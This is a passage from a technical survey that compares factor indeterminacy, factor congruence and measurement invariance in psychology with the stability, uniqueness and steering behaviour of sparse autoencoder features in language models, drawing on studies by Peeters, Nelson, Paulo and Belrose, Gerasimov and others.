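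Michael Maraun argued the opposite in 1996, in the lead article of a special issue of *Multivariate Behavioral Research*. He held that satisfying the model's equations is the only criterion for being a common factor of a set of tests. Infinitely many variables satisfy them, so he concluded that the posterior distribution has no single unknown quantity to describe, and that the idea of such a quantity comes from outside the model. The replies were often sharp. One critic objected that the same reasoning would force psychologists to discard almost all of their measurement methods. To avoid this problem, the critic defined a factor by a whole domain of behaviour, of which the tests are a sample.

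The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether a factor is anything more than whatever satisfies the equations. Three poor thermometers leave a room's temperature uncertain, but nobody doubts that the room has one, because physicists can identify temperature in other ways. Bartholomew's reply suits factors that can likewise be identified in other ways. Maraun's position is stronger for a factor known only from its loadings, because it is hard to see what could make one version on the cone the true one.

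Peeters accepts that analysts should report the uncertainty, but replies to Bartholomew that the estimates still violate the model even when analysts do so. *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) compares indeterminacy to the uncertainty that physical scientists attach to every measurement. The paper warns that researchers mostly ignore indeterminacy, although it weakens the link between a factor and the concept the factor is supposed to measure.

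Defenders of the factor model have often appealed, as the critic did, to an infinite domain of tests that all depend on the same factors. Steiger considers this circular, because nobody has explained how to define such a domain without presupposing the factors, and writes that indeterminacy disappears only in "a kind of factor analytic never-never land". Stanley Mulaik suggested adding tests over a series of studies and checking each time that the earlier factors still fit. Steiger replies that, after each study, the factors are only as determinate as that study's tests make them. That is true, but a finite set of tests can make them determinate enough. If thirty-four tests each load .6 on a single factor, any two versions of that factor must correlate at .90 or more, and few psychologists need better than that. The harder part is finding thirty-four tests of one ability that don't also require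 a second factor.

### Thousands of variables

In June 2026 Peeters proved a general version of the infinite-battery result, covering correlated factors and any pattern of loadings that can be identified from the data. The number of factors must stay fixed and below half the number of variables. Each factor must influence a fixed fraction of the variables, and the nonzero loadings, weighted by the precision of their variables, must not shrink towards zero. Under these conditions, as the number of variables grows without limit, the cone closes around the estimate and the estimated scores take on the distribution of the true factors, whether or not it is bell-shaped.

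Tests with weak loadings can still determine a factor well if there are many of them. A thousand tests that each load .2 give an S of 41.7 and a lowest correlation of .95. But if the first test contributes 1 to S and each later test contributes half as much as the one before, S never reaches 2, and the lowest correlation stays below a third however many tests we add.

Peeters concludes that the factor model may not suit traditional questionnaires but suits data with thousands of variables, such as high-resolution images. This makes the infinite battery more practical, but Steiger's objection still applies because the theorem assumes that all the new variables follow the same model with the same factors.

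The result also counts against forcing loadings to be exactly zero, as some estimation methods do to make factors easier to name. If a hundred variables really load .2 on a factor, they contribute 4.2 to S, and setting those loadings to zero discards that information. Peeters prefers rotating the factors toward approximate simple structure, which makes the loadings easier to read but keeps the small ones.

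Peeters connects indeterminacy to posterior collapse, a fault in the variational autoencoders (VAEs) used in the disentanglement experiments described earlier. For each input, a VAE's encoder gives a posterior distribution over codes. In posterior collapse, this distribution is the same as the one assumed before seeing any input, so the code contains no information about the input. Researchers have attributed the collapse to the approximations used in training, poor local optima and decoders that are too flexible.

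The factor model can collapse without any of these, because its posterior distribution is exact. If S is .01, the posterior variance is .99, and the best estimate is close to 0 for everyone. Peeters therefore regards collapse as a consequence of indeterminacy and expects it to get worse in models with several random layers, where each layer has fewer variables below it to determine it. The calculation shows that collapse can happen without a training fault, but indeterminacy is less convincing as an explanation of every case. A picture has thousands of pixels, which by Peeters's own theorem should determine a small number of factors well, so collapse in a model of pictures may need one of the older explanations.

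### Why dictionaries need sparsity

A vector of 768 activations may be too small to count as the large battery that Peeters recommends, because the theorem requires fewer than 384 factors and an SAE on such a vector may have 4,096 directions. Suppose the features were bell-shaped, uncorrelated and equally variable. Even without noise, 768 numbers could determine only 768 of the 4,096 unknowns. The best estimates would capture 19 per cent of a feature's variance on average, and the lowest possible correlation between two valid versions of the same feature would average about −.6. A wider network would not help if the number of features grew in proportion.

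Sparsity makes activations easier to recover when features outnumber dimensions. In Shi and colleagues' example, two features share one dimension, but a nonlinear readout recovers most of what a linear one misses because the features rarely occur together. If we knew which 40 of the 4,096 directions were active on a token, we would have only 40 strengths to find from 768 measurements, well within Peeters's limits. Whether the feature activations are determined therefore depends on whether the activation vector determines which directions are active.

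An SAE's user may never notice if the feature activations aren't uniquely determined, because the encoder returns exactly one code for every input. A formula for factor scores also returns exactly one set of scores for each person. Getting a single answer from either procedure doesn't show that other values would fit worse.

### One dictionary, two codes

Nelson and colleagues proved that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and reconstruct every input equally well, yet activate different directions. Their construction works in a plane. Let four of the dictionary's directions be

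d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (.89, .45), d₄ = (.45, .89),

and let the encoder use two of them at a time. The activation vector (1, 1) is equal to d₁ + d₂, but it is also equal to .75d₃ + .75d₄. Both codes are exact, and they have no active direction in common. A penalty on total strength would favour the second code, which adds up to 1.49 instead of 2. The TopK rule counts only the number of active directions, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

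Unlike factor scores, the strengths of d₁ and d₂ are fixed once we choose d₁ and d₂, so there is no arbitrary remainder u or continuous cone of solutions. The alternatives are separate, and a user would describe the same token with different features depending on which alternative the encoder had learned.

The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, and Nelson and colleagues note that this was already well known in research on sparse codes. Their construction places all the dictionary's directions in a space with only as many dimensions as there are active directions, which is far more crowded than one would expect in a trained SAE. The construction refutes the assumption that a stable dictionary guarantees stable codes, but how often codes are ambiguous in practice has to be measured.

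### When the code is nearly unique

The main condition that Nelson and colleagues propose concerns lengths. Take any two inputs and collect all the directions that are active on either of them. Every code *z* that uses only these directions must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1, which means that the reconstruction is roughly as long as the code. Perpendicular directions meet this condition with δ = 0.

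Suppose that two codes, *z* and *z*′, both reconstruct an input with an error no longer than ε, and that their active sets both occur in the data. Then D(z − z′) is at most 2ε long, so the condition gives

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ).

If the reconstruction is perfect, the two codes must be identical. In the example with four directions, the difference between the codes has a length of 1.76, but the dictionary maps it to zero, so no δ below 1 satisfies the condition. The condition covers only sets of directions that occur in the data, so researchers can estimate δ from a trained SAE. For the same reason, the guarantee holds only for data of the same kind.

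Two separately trained SAEs also have different dictionaries. To show that both dictionaries and codes nearly agree, Nelson and colleagues need several more assumptions:

- For every feature, there are two inputs whose active sets have only that feature in common. For any two features, there are also inputs with entirely separate active sets that contain one feature each.
- Within each active set, the strengths vary enough to reveal every direction.
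- The reconstruction error is small on every input.

The first assumption is stricter than Nelson and colleagues' summary of it, which is that no two features always occur together. If a feature for Paris is never active without a feature for cities, any two inputs about Paris share both features, so the theorem does not apply, even though the city feature often occurs without the Paris feature. A trained SAE might still meet the assumption because of absorption, which switches off the city feature whenever the Paris feature is active. Two SAEs could then produce closely matching codes that both omit the city feature for inputs about Paris.

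The second assumption replaces an earlier assumption about strengths that was too weak. Nelson and colleagues found the problem after the paper's acceptance, when they worked through the proof in the proof checker Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The original assumption required one batch of inputs with the same active set and sufficiently varied strengths, but the proof also needs the batch to have a common active set in the second SAE. The new assumption requires the strengths to fill a region with nonzero volume. At least one part of that region then contains a varied batch, no matter how the second SAE divides the region among its own active sets.

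The third assumption is the most demanding. For inputs of length 1 with 40 active directions and δ = .1, the formula allows an error of at most about .006, even if the strengths vary as favourably as possible. The best SAE on artificial data had a typical error of about .03. The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so SAEs can agree without meeting them, but it doesn't explain the agreement Nelson and colleagues observed.

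### How far the codes agree in practice

In the experiments described earlier, Nelson and colleagues also compared the codes of SAEs trained from different starting points. After matching the directions, they divided the number of directions active in both codes by the number active in either. With 40 active directions in each code, a score of .40 means the two SAEs share about 23 of them. The table shows the scores as they add their three modifications one at a time. In the clustered data, some true directions resemble one another. DINOv2 is an image model.

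| SAE | Artificial data | Clustered artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | .11 | .15 | .40 | .52 |
| With negative codes allowed | .49 | .39 | .63 | .52 |
| With a penalty on overlap as well | .49 | .50 | .53 | .59 |
| With a five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | .87 | .38 | .36 |

On artificial data, all the modifications together almost eliminate the disagreement. On the language model, allowing negative codes helps most. It raises the number of shared directions from about 23 to 31 of 40 and reduces the typical difference between two codes from 49 to 21 per cent of their length. The other two changes then undo much of the gain in shared directions. The five-step encoder gives the most accurate reconstruction on Pythia, but its active sets agree slightly less than those of the standard SAE. Nelson and colleagues attribute this mainly to training, but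 say the SAEs may also be too small.

They also replaced each encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a stronger search method that builds up a code one direction at a time. On the simpler artificial data with negative codes allowed, this raised the agreement from .49 to .91 without changing the dictionaries. The dictionaries therefore nearly determined the codes, but the simple encoder had failed to find them. On Pythia, the replacement lowered the agreement from .63 to .40, possibly because many different codes reconstruct a real activation vector about equally well, and two simple encoders produce similar codes more often than two runs of the stronger search do. But the two dictionaries also differed somewhat, with an average cosine of .87 between matched directions, and the experiment cannot separate the two sources of disagreement.

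The overlap penalty seems to make the codes better determined. On Pythia, it raised agreement under the stronger search from .40 to .47, even though the dictionaries themselves agreed slightly less. This had little effect on how useful the features were. A classifier that uses a few SAE features to detect a known concept was right about 91 per cent of the time with every version. In a test of removing a misleading association by setting features to zero, the standard SAE scored .38, the version with the penalty .35, and the one with the five-step encoder .29. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test may favour the standard SAE, because zero clearly means "absent" only when codes can't be negative.

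## Whether the same factors and features come back

Two SAEs may give the same token different codes because they have learned different dictionaries. Psychologists face a similar problem when they give a battery of tests to a second group of people and get factors that roughly resemble those from the first. They can measure how similar two factors are, and they have a stricter set of checks for whether scores mean the same thing in both groups.

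### Congruence and invariance

Cyril Burt introduced the measure in 1948, and Ledyard Tucker later made it popular. If the tests load a₁, a₂, … on a factor in one sample and b₁, b₂, … on a factor in the other, Tucker's congruence coefficient is

Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ / √(Σⱼ aⱼ² × Σⱼ bⱼ²).

The congruence coefficient is the cosine of the angle between two factors' columns of loadings. By the usual rule, values from .85 to .94 indicate fair similarity, and factors with a value of .95 or higher count as the same. Psychologists prefer it to an ordinary correlation between the loadings because the correlation ignores their average size. For example, a general factor with loadings of .6, .6, .5 and .5 is nearly the same as one with loadings of .5, .5, .6 and .6. Their congruence is .98, but the loadings correlate at −1.

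The same property makes high congruence easy to reach when all the loadings are positive. If the loadings of two general factors were drawn independently at random between .3 and .8, their congruence over many tests would still be about .94, just short of the level at which psychologists call two factors equal.

Congruence is also unaffected by a proportional change in the loadings, so it is still 1 if every loading in the second group is half that in the first. Measurement invariance is stricter, because it requires people with the same factor score to have the same distribution of test scores, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually distinguish four levels of invariance.

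| Level | What must be equal in both groups | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which tests load on which factors | puzzles also require verbal ability in a group that reads the instructions in a second language |
| Metric | the loadings | vocabulary loads .8 in one group and .5 in the other |
| Scalar | the expected score at a given factor score | one group gets an easier word list, worth .3 to everyone |
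| Strict | the unique variances | one group takes the test in a noisy room |

They add these requirements one at a time and check whether the model fits noticeably worse. Strict invariance rarely holds. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance. Without it, two groups with equal verbal ability could differ in vocabulary, as they do by .3 in the example above. The political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues object that such tests penalise the constructs on which groups differ most, and would rather check whether scores relate to other measures as expected. Their opponents reply that this check already assumes the scores are comparable.

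### Two kinds of seed

Networks and SAEs both start training from random values set by a number called the seed. Changing the SAE's seed is a much milder test than changing the network's.

| What changes | Counterpart in psychology | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's seed | the same scores, analysed again from another starting point | directions or codes |
| The text | new people, same tests | directions |
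| The network's seed | same people, new tests | codes |

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a new random seed leaves the network, the text and the activation vectors unchanged. If a psychologist's software returned different factors each time it analysed the same table of correlations, the psychologist would suspect the calculation before the theory. Finding a feature again with a new seed is therefore weak evidence that the feature is real, but failing to find it again is a serious problem for anyone who wants to name individual features.

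Feature directions from two networks trained with different seeds have no common coordinates, just like columns of factor loadings from different tests. But one can run the same text through both networks and compare the features' activations, as Bricken and colleagues did for their Arabic feature.

None of these seed comparisons tests invariance, which would require checking, for instance, whether a given strength of a feature means the same thing in English prose and in computer code.

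### Matching directions at .7

SAE researchers usually compare directions by cosine, which is the same calculation as congruence, but many accept a match at .7. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They ran it once on the dictionary directions and once on the encoder's weights. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least .7 each time.

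*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses this strict count. It also reports the share of features whose nearest neighbour has a cosine above .7, and the average cosine with the nearest neighbour. These three quantities are easy to confuse.

A cut-off of .7 is very low by psychologists' standards. In the example of four tests from earlier sections (vocabulary, reading, puzzles and mazes), the verbal factor has loadings of .80, .80, 0 and 0, and the general factor has a loading of .69 on every test. The cosine between them is .71, so a cut-off of .7 would count them as the same factor. If we ignore signs, the spatial factor would also match the contrast between verbal and spatial tests. The whole solution would then seem to have replicated, even though the two versions differ by a 45-degree rotation.

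In many dimensions, however, a cosine of .7 is very unlikely to arise by chance. With four tests, two random columns of loadings have a cosine above .7 about one time in five, ignoring signs. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 16,384 random ones typically has a cosine of only about .14. But real dictionary directions are not spread evenly over all the dimensions. If they all lay in a 20-dimensional subspace, a random direction in it would have about three matches above .7 among the 16,384. A cut-off therefore needs a baseline from comparable data in which the features should not recur. Even then, the baseline can only rule out coincidence, because two perpendicular features that rotate by 45 degrees within their plane still have a cosine of .71 with their original directions, in any number of dimensions.

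Paulo and Belrose chose a cut-off of .7 because the cosines between their matched features formed two humps, which .7 roughly separated. This is a better reason than convention, but the dividing line could be elsewhere for other SAEs.

### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

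Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored .87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only .10 with it and was explained as responding to characters embedded in longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have learned of the Supreme Court feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way but does not list the features the model "truly" uses.

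Matches between published dictionaries may also depend on a shared seed. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, which probably made the features easier to match.

The essay *Position* is more optimistic and reports a consistency of .80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This figure is the average cosine between matched directions, so it is not comparable with a share of 42 per cent. In the same results, 83 per cent of the matched pairs had a cosine above .58. The SAEs were also half the size of Paulo and Belrose's and used a different part of the network. For each design, the researchers tried several settings and kept the one with the highest consistency over three runs. This is a fair way to show what is attainable,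 but an SAE with settings chosen for another purpose may be less consistent.

Features that were active more often were more consistent, with an average cosine of .51 for the rarest group and .96 for the most frequent. Features with similar directions also had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of matched features' explanations from 1 to 10, and the average rating was 8.3 for the pairs with the highest cosines and 1.7 for those with the lowest.

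Experiments with artificial data in *Position* suggest one reason consistency is hard to achieve. When an SAE had 160 directions for 80 true features, the average cosine between the true features and their best matches was .95, but the agreement between two such SAEs was only .77. When there are more directions than features, several directions can represent the same feature acceptably, and different runs learn different ones. With 80 directions for 800 features, the two figures fell to .75 and .60.

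The studies disagree about which kind of SAE finds the same features more consistently. *Position* ranks TopK SAEs above the older design, which penalizes total activation strength, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. In *Position*, the older SAEs had more directions that were rarely active, and these lower an average over the whole dictionary.

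### Ninety-six autoencoders on GPT-2

Two or three runs can show how often a dictionary's features recur on average, but they reveal little about any one feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 directions, with 64 active at a time. For each feature in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine of at least .7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs.

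Few features were close to that average. About half were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about a tenth were unstable, meaning they reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer. With training ten times as long, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent. In other models, layers and dictionary sizes, it ranged from 0.5 per cent in one layer of Gemma-2 2B to 47 per cent in a large dictionary for Pythia-160M.

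Gerasimov and colleagues also compared designs. JumpReLU, in the table below, is an SAE that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | .833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | .884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | .892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | .862 | 62% | 5.3% |

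The most stable SAE design reconstructs the activations worst. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that few comparisons of SAE designs check whether differences between designs exceed those between two seeds of the same design.

Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable and unstable features to see how much each group mattered. Unstable features were active less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent, so the researchers switched off four times as many of them. This reduced the variance explained only slightly and made GPT-2's predictions modestly worse. Switching off the smaller number of stable features did much more harm to both. We would expect something like this from the way SAEs are trained. If a feature accounts for a lot of variance, a small error in its direction noticeably increases the loss, so training settles on nearly the same direction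 each time. For a weak feature, many directions give about the same loss, so training can settle on a different one each time.

The explanations of stable and unstable features also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of explanations for unstable features and 11 per cent for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent for unstable features and 32 per cent for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "wr", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88 per cent accuracy using only the explanations.

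As a baseline, the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable group nearly vanished over a wide range of cut-offs. Checking whether features reappear can therefore help identify a random network even when its features get good explanation scores, as they did in Heap and colleagues' study.

### Stable regions, unstable directions

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable features of different SAEs at least occupied the same part of activation space. They took the *r* main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable features and measured how much of another SAE's unstable features lay within the space that these directions span:

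‖PX‖² / ‖X‖².

Here X contains the second SAE's unstable directions, and P projects them onto the space from the first. The result is 1 if they lie entirely inside that space and 0 if they are perpendicular to it. The space from one SAE approximated the unstable features of the others well. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

The four-test example shows the same distinction in factor analysis. The verbal and spatial factors lie in the same plane as the general factor and the contrast, so the measure above would be 1, even though no factor in one solution has a cosine above .71 with any factor in the other. If unstable SAE features also result from a free choice of axes within a shared space, two SAEs could represent the same region of activation space with no features in common.

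Artificial data showed that this can happen. The researchers placed 80 features in general positions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. The first 80 came back in nearly every SAE, but the other 20 came back only about a quarter of the time. Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain this low rate, because four directions spaced evenly around a plane put every other direction in it within 45 degrees of one of them, which just meets the cut-off. The low rate suggests that many of the learned directions pointed partly out of the plane.

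In GPT-2, the shared region is also far larger than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A random 450-dimensional space would already contain 59 per cent of the squared length of a typical direction. The evidence therefore supports a reproducible but loosely bounded region, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature results from rotation.

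They also built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often across several runs. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but some of their directions had drifted towards less reproducible ones. This suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

### Separately trained networks

Two SAEs trained on the same model can differ, and comparisons between models have to allow for this. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with different seeds had an average similarity of only .376 at the same layer, on a scale where an SAE compared with itself scores 1. A low score between two models may therefore come from the SAEs rather than from a difference between the models.

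McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds, along with several tiny transformers trained to check whether brackets match. An SAE trained on one copy failed on the others. From the middle layers onwards, its reconstructions were worse than simply predicting the average activation vector every time. McCann then ran the same text through two copies and found the rotation R that brought their activation vectors closest together, by minimising

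‖A₂R − A₁‖²,

where each row of A₁ and A₂ is one token's activation vector in the first and second copy. After this rotation, the first copy's SAE explained between 85 and 99 per cent of the variance in the second.

The rotations were large and looked random. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, compared with about 32.00 expected for random rotations in 512 dimensions. Since the architecture gives the residual stream no preferred axes, there is little reason to expect two training runs to end up with the same axes.

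*Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026), a LessWrong post, concludes that two networks learn the same features up to a rotation. The evidence for individual features is weaker than the title suggests. McCann ran one SAE on both networks and correlated each feature's activity between them across tokens. The average correlation rose from almost zero before the rotation to between .25 and .44 after it, depending on the layer. This is still far below the .91 for Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, although that feature was hand-picked.

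An SAE can reconstruct data well if the overall shape of the data cloud is right, even when the data contain no sparse features. In the bracket networks, McCann's SAEs explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in Gaussian noise with the same mean and correlations as the activations, almost as much as they explained in another network after rotation. The post says that a pair of large models would refute the account if rotation failed to improve reconstruction between them. But rotation could easily improve reconstruction just because the two models' activation clouds have similar shapes.

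Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rotation. SAEs trained separately on the different copies of Pythia had matching directions, with an average cosine of .91 to .93 before any rotation. If the networks' features differ by a random rotation, the directions should hardly match. McCann takes this to mean that the dictionaries agree while the encoders do not, but a rotation of activation space affects both. McCann does not say whether the SAEs started from the same seed. If they did, their directions may match because training on only 65,536 tokens had barely moved them. A shared seed probably also helped the matches in Gemma Scope.

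### Errors that replicate

A method can return the same wrong answer every time. Principal component analysis has no random starting point, so on the four tests it always gives a general component and a contrast, even if the people tested have two separate abilities. In the hedging example, where an SAE had one direction for two features, the best direction was tilted 13 degrees away from the true one. If two SAEs were trained well, their learned directions would have a cosine of 1 with each other and .97 with the true feature, and training with more seeds would not reveal the error.

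Two SAEs with more directions than there are true features can learn different dictionaries even when each has recovered those features well. A difference between two dictionaries therefore doesn't show that either is badly wrong.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends trying several SAE designs, since a result that holds across them is stronger evidence than one from a single design. Comparing designs can expose errors specific to one of them, but not errors they share. For example, absorption can occur both with a penalty on total strength and with the TopK rule, so an SAE of each kind could learn a "labrador" direction that also contains "dog".

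## What interventions show

A factor or feature can recur across samples and still be the wrong one, so researchers who want to know what it does have to look for its effects. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that anyone who takes the factor model literally already believes in such effects. Suppose a psychologist concludes from test scores that John is more intelligent than Jane. The model gives a probability that this conclusion is wrong. But it can be wrong only if John and Jane have true positions on the factor apart from their scores, which they would not have if the factor were just a summary of those scores.

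A realist then has to explain how the true position is connected to the scores. In a factor model of dominance, people agree that they would make good military leaders because they are dominant. The direction is reversed for socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise improves a person's status. Borsboom and colleagues hold that a model like the one for dominance makes sense only if the factor is a common cause of the answers, meaning that it exists before them and helps to produce them.

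This argument is about what users of the model assume, and a good fit does not prove those assumptions right. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins instead of answering questions, and the results fit a standard model of test answers perfectly.

### Differences between people

According to Borsboom and colleagues, the usual data support only claims about differences between people. They support the claim that someone less intelligent than Einstein would have scored lower if tested in his place, but not that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent. The model treats his intelligence as a constant, so it cannot explain any change in him.

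Skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, so a factor analysis of a thousand typists would give a factor with positive loadings on speed and accuracy. But a typist who hurries makes more mistakes, so a factor analysis of one person's typing on a thousand days could give a factor with loadings of opposite signs. Borsboom and colleagues point out that a model can fit a population without fitting most of its members.

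Height is an easier case because differences within a person and between people have the same effect on reach. Platform shoes let Einstein reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could. Borsboom and colleagues argue that comparing people cannot establish that intelligence works the same way, though they leave open that it might.

The philosopher Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within the person. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credited this argument with showing how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. Whoever is right about the word "cause", evidence about Einstein himself would have to come from following him over time or changing something about him.

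### Setting a factor's value

Psychologists have no intervention that changes only intelligence. A reading programme may improve verbal ability, but it also makes children more confident and more familiar with tests. Psychologists also cannot easily check what they have changed, because they can usually measure a factor only through the tests it is supposed to explain. If vocabulary and reading both load .8 on verbal ability and both rise by .4, the programme may have raised verbal ability by half a unit, or it may have taught two separate skills.

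In a network, researchers can set a feature's value directly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the usual procedure, called clamping, which sets one entry of the SAE's code to a chosen value α and leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. Because the decoder is linear, the new activation vector is

x + (α − z_f)d_f,

where z_f is the feature's current value and d_f its direction. Setting α to zero removes the feature. Researchers can also skip the encoder and add a fixed multiple of any direction, which is the simplest form of steering.

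An SAE learns from differences between tokens, whereas clamping a feature tests what a different value would do to the same token in the same context. Psychologists lack this kind of experiment. The comparison with platform shoes still applies, though. A clamped token should behave like one that naturally has the new value, but this becomes doubtful when researchers push a feature far beyond its usual range.

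The formula also doesn't mark d_f as a unit of the network. In the example of the four tests, a rise of one unit in verbal ability in the model with correlated factors corresponds to a rise of 1.12 in the first factor and a fall of .30 in the second in the model with uncorrelated factors. Both models would correctly predict the result if someone could make this change.

### Changing correlated concepts separately

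Many steering experiments change one concept and measure only that concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) also measured the effect on other concepts. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific. They varied how strongly two values, such as positive sentiment and science, correlated in the SAEs' training sentences, but kept the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the same.

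Before any steering, the features looked well separated. Most responded to a single concept, although a classifier needed at least ten features to detect a concept well. Correlations of up to .5 did little harm to classifiers trained on labelled sentences or to one of the SAE designs. Stronger correlations made most methods, including the classifiers, worse at isolating the concepts. SSAE, a design that learns from contrasts between texts, showed little decline until the correlation reached 1, meaning the two values always occurred together.

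Mueller and colleagues then chose the feature with the largest estimated influence on each value and set it to five times its highest strength in the training data. Classifiers on the last layer measured the change in the log-odds of every value. The selectivity of a feature is

effect on the intended value / sum of effects on values of other concepts,

with every effect counted as positive. The table gives average selectivity when the correlation in the SAE's training data was weak and when it was strong.

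| SAE | Correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | .1 | .30 | .25 |
| ReLU | .9 | .30 | .25 |
| TopK | .1 | .27 | .25 |
| TopK | .9 | .30 | .32 |
| SSAE | .1 | .33 | .30 |
| SSAE | .9 | .62 | .25 |

These scores are low, but better than they look, because the denominator is a sum of side effects. The four concepts have eleven values in total, so steering one concept leaves seven to nine values in the others. If the sum includes all of these, a feature that affected every value equally would score between .11 and .14. A score of .30 means that the average side effect was a little under half the size of the intended effect. Some features did much better; the best TopK feature on Gemma scored 1.21.

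Stronger correlations in the SAE's training data did not make the side effects worse, so the side effects probably had another source. One possible source is the size of the intervention, since no natural sentence activates a feature at five times its maximum. Another is the language model itself, which learned from ordinary text, where sentiment, domain and voice correlate. If the model has learned that scientists often write in the passive, activating a "science" feature should make the passive more likely, even if the feature represents only science.

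A low selectivity score can be misleading, as the mutualism model shows. In this model, abilities help one another grow. In the example with sixteen abilities, raising one limit gives a selectivity of 1.14/(15 × .19) = .40, even though the sixteen limits are separate causes. To distinguish a mixed feature from a clean one with real consequences, researchers could steer "science" while holding the network's later representation of voice fixed. If the effect on voice came from links between the two concepts, other side effects of the steering might also shrink.

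Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between .93 and 1.00, where 1 means perfect prediction. They take this as evidence that the features act on separate subspaces, and they rightly stress that separate subspaces do not guarantee independent effects. But additive effects are weak evidence for separate subspaces. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, the effects of any two interventions add up, even when both are along the same direction. Effects also add up this way in the mutualism model.

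### Which directions steer best

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared how well steering methods work in practice. They took lists of 500 concepts from the descriptions of public SAE features, then used each method to steer Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B to include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 for fluency gets 0 overall, even if it strongly expresses the concept.

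Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning, which changes the model's weights. SAE features did worse than difference in means, a very simple method that averages the activation vectors for texts with the concept and for texts without it, then subtracts one average from the other. Wu and colleagues used only 144 labelled examples for each concept.

Part of the SAEs' disadvantage may have come from poor labels. In their partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature often active in posts tagged "baseball", but rarely in others, got that label. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. With these changes, SAE features came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning, but still did not match prompting. However, they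 screened features for likely influence on the output and kept only the fifty best matches. The results show that some SAE features steer well, but an arbitrary concept may not have such a feature.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steer about as well as trained methods, even though using neurons requires no dictionary. A Claude agent or a simple search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them, their descriptions and the words they promoted. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Having so many neurons to choose from does not by itself explain the steering result. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, but the best of that many random directions in its 4,096-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of only about .07 with a given target.

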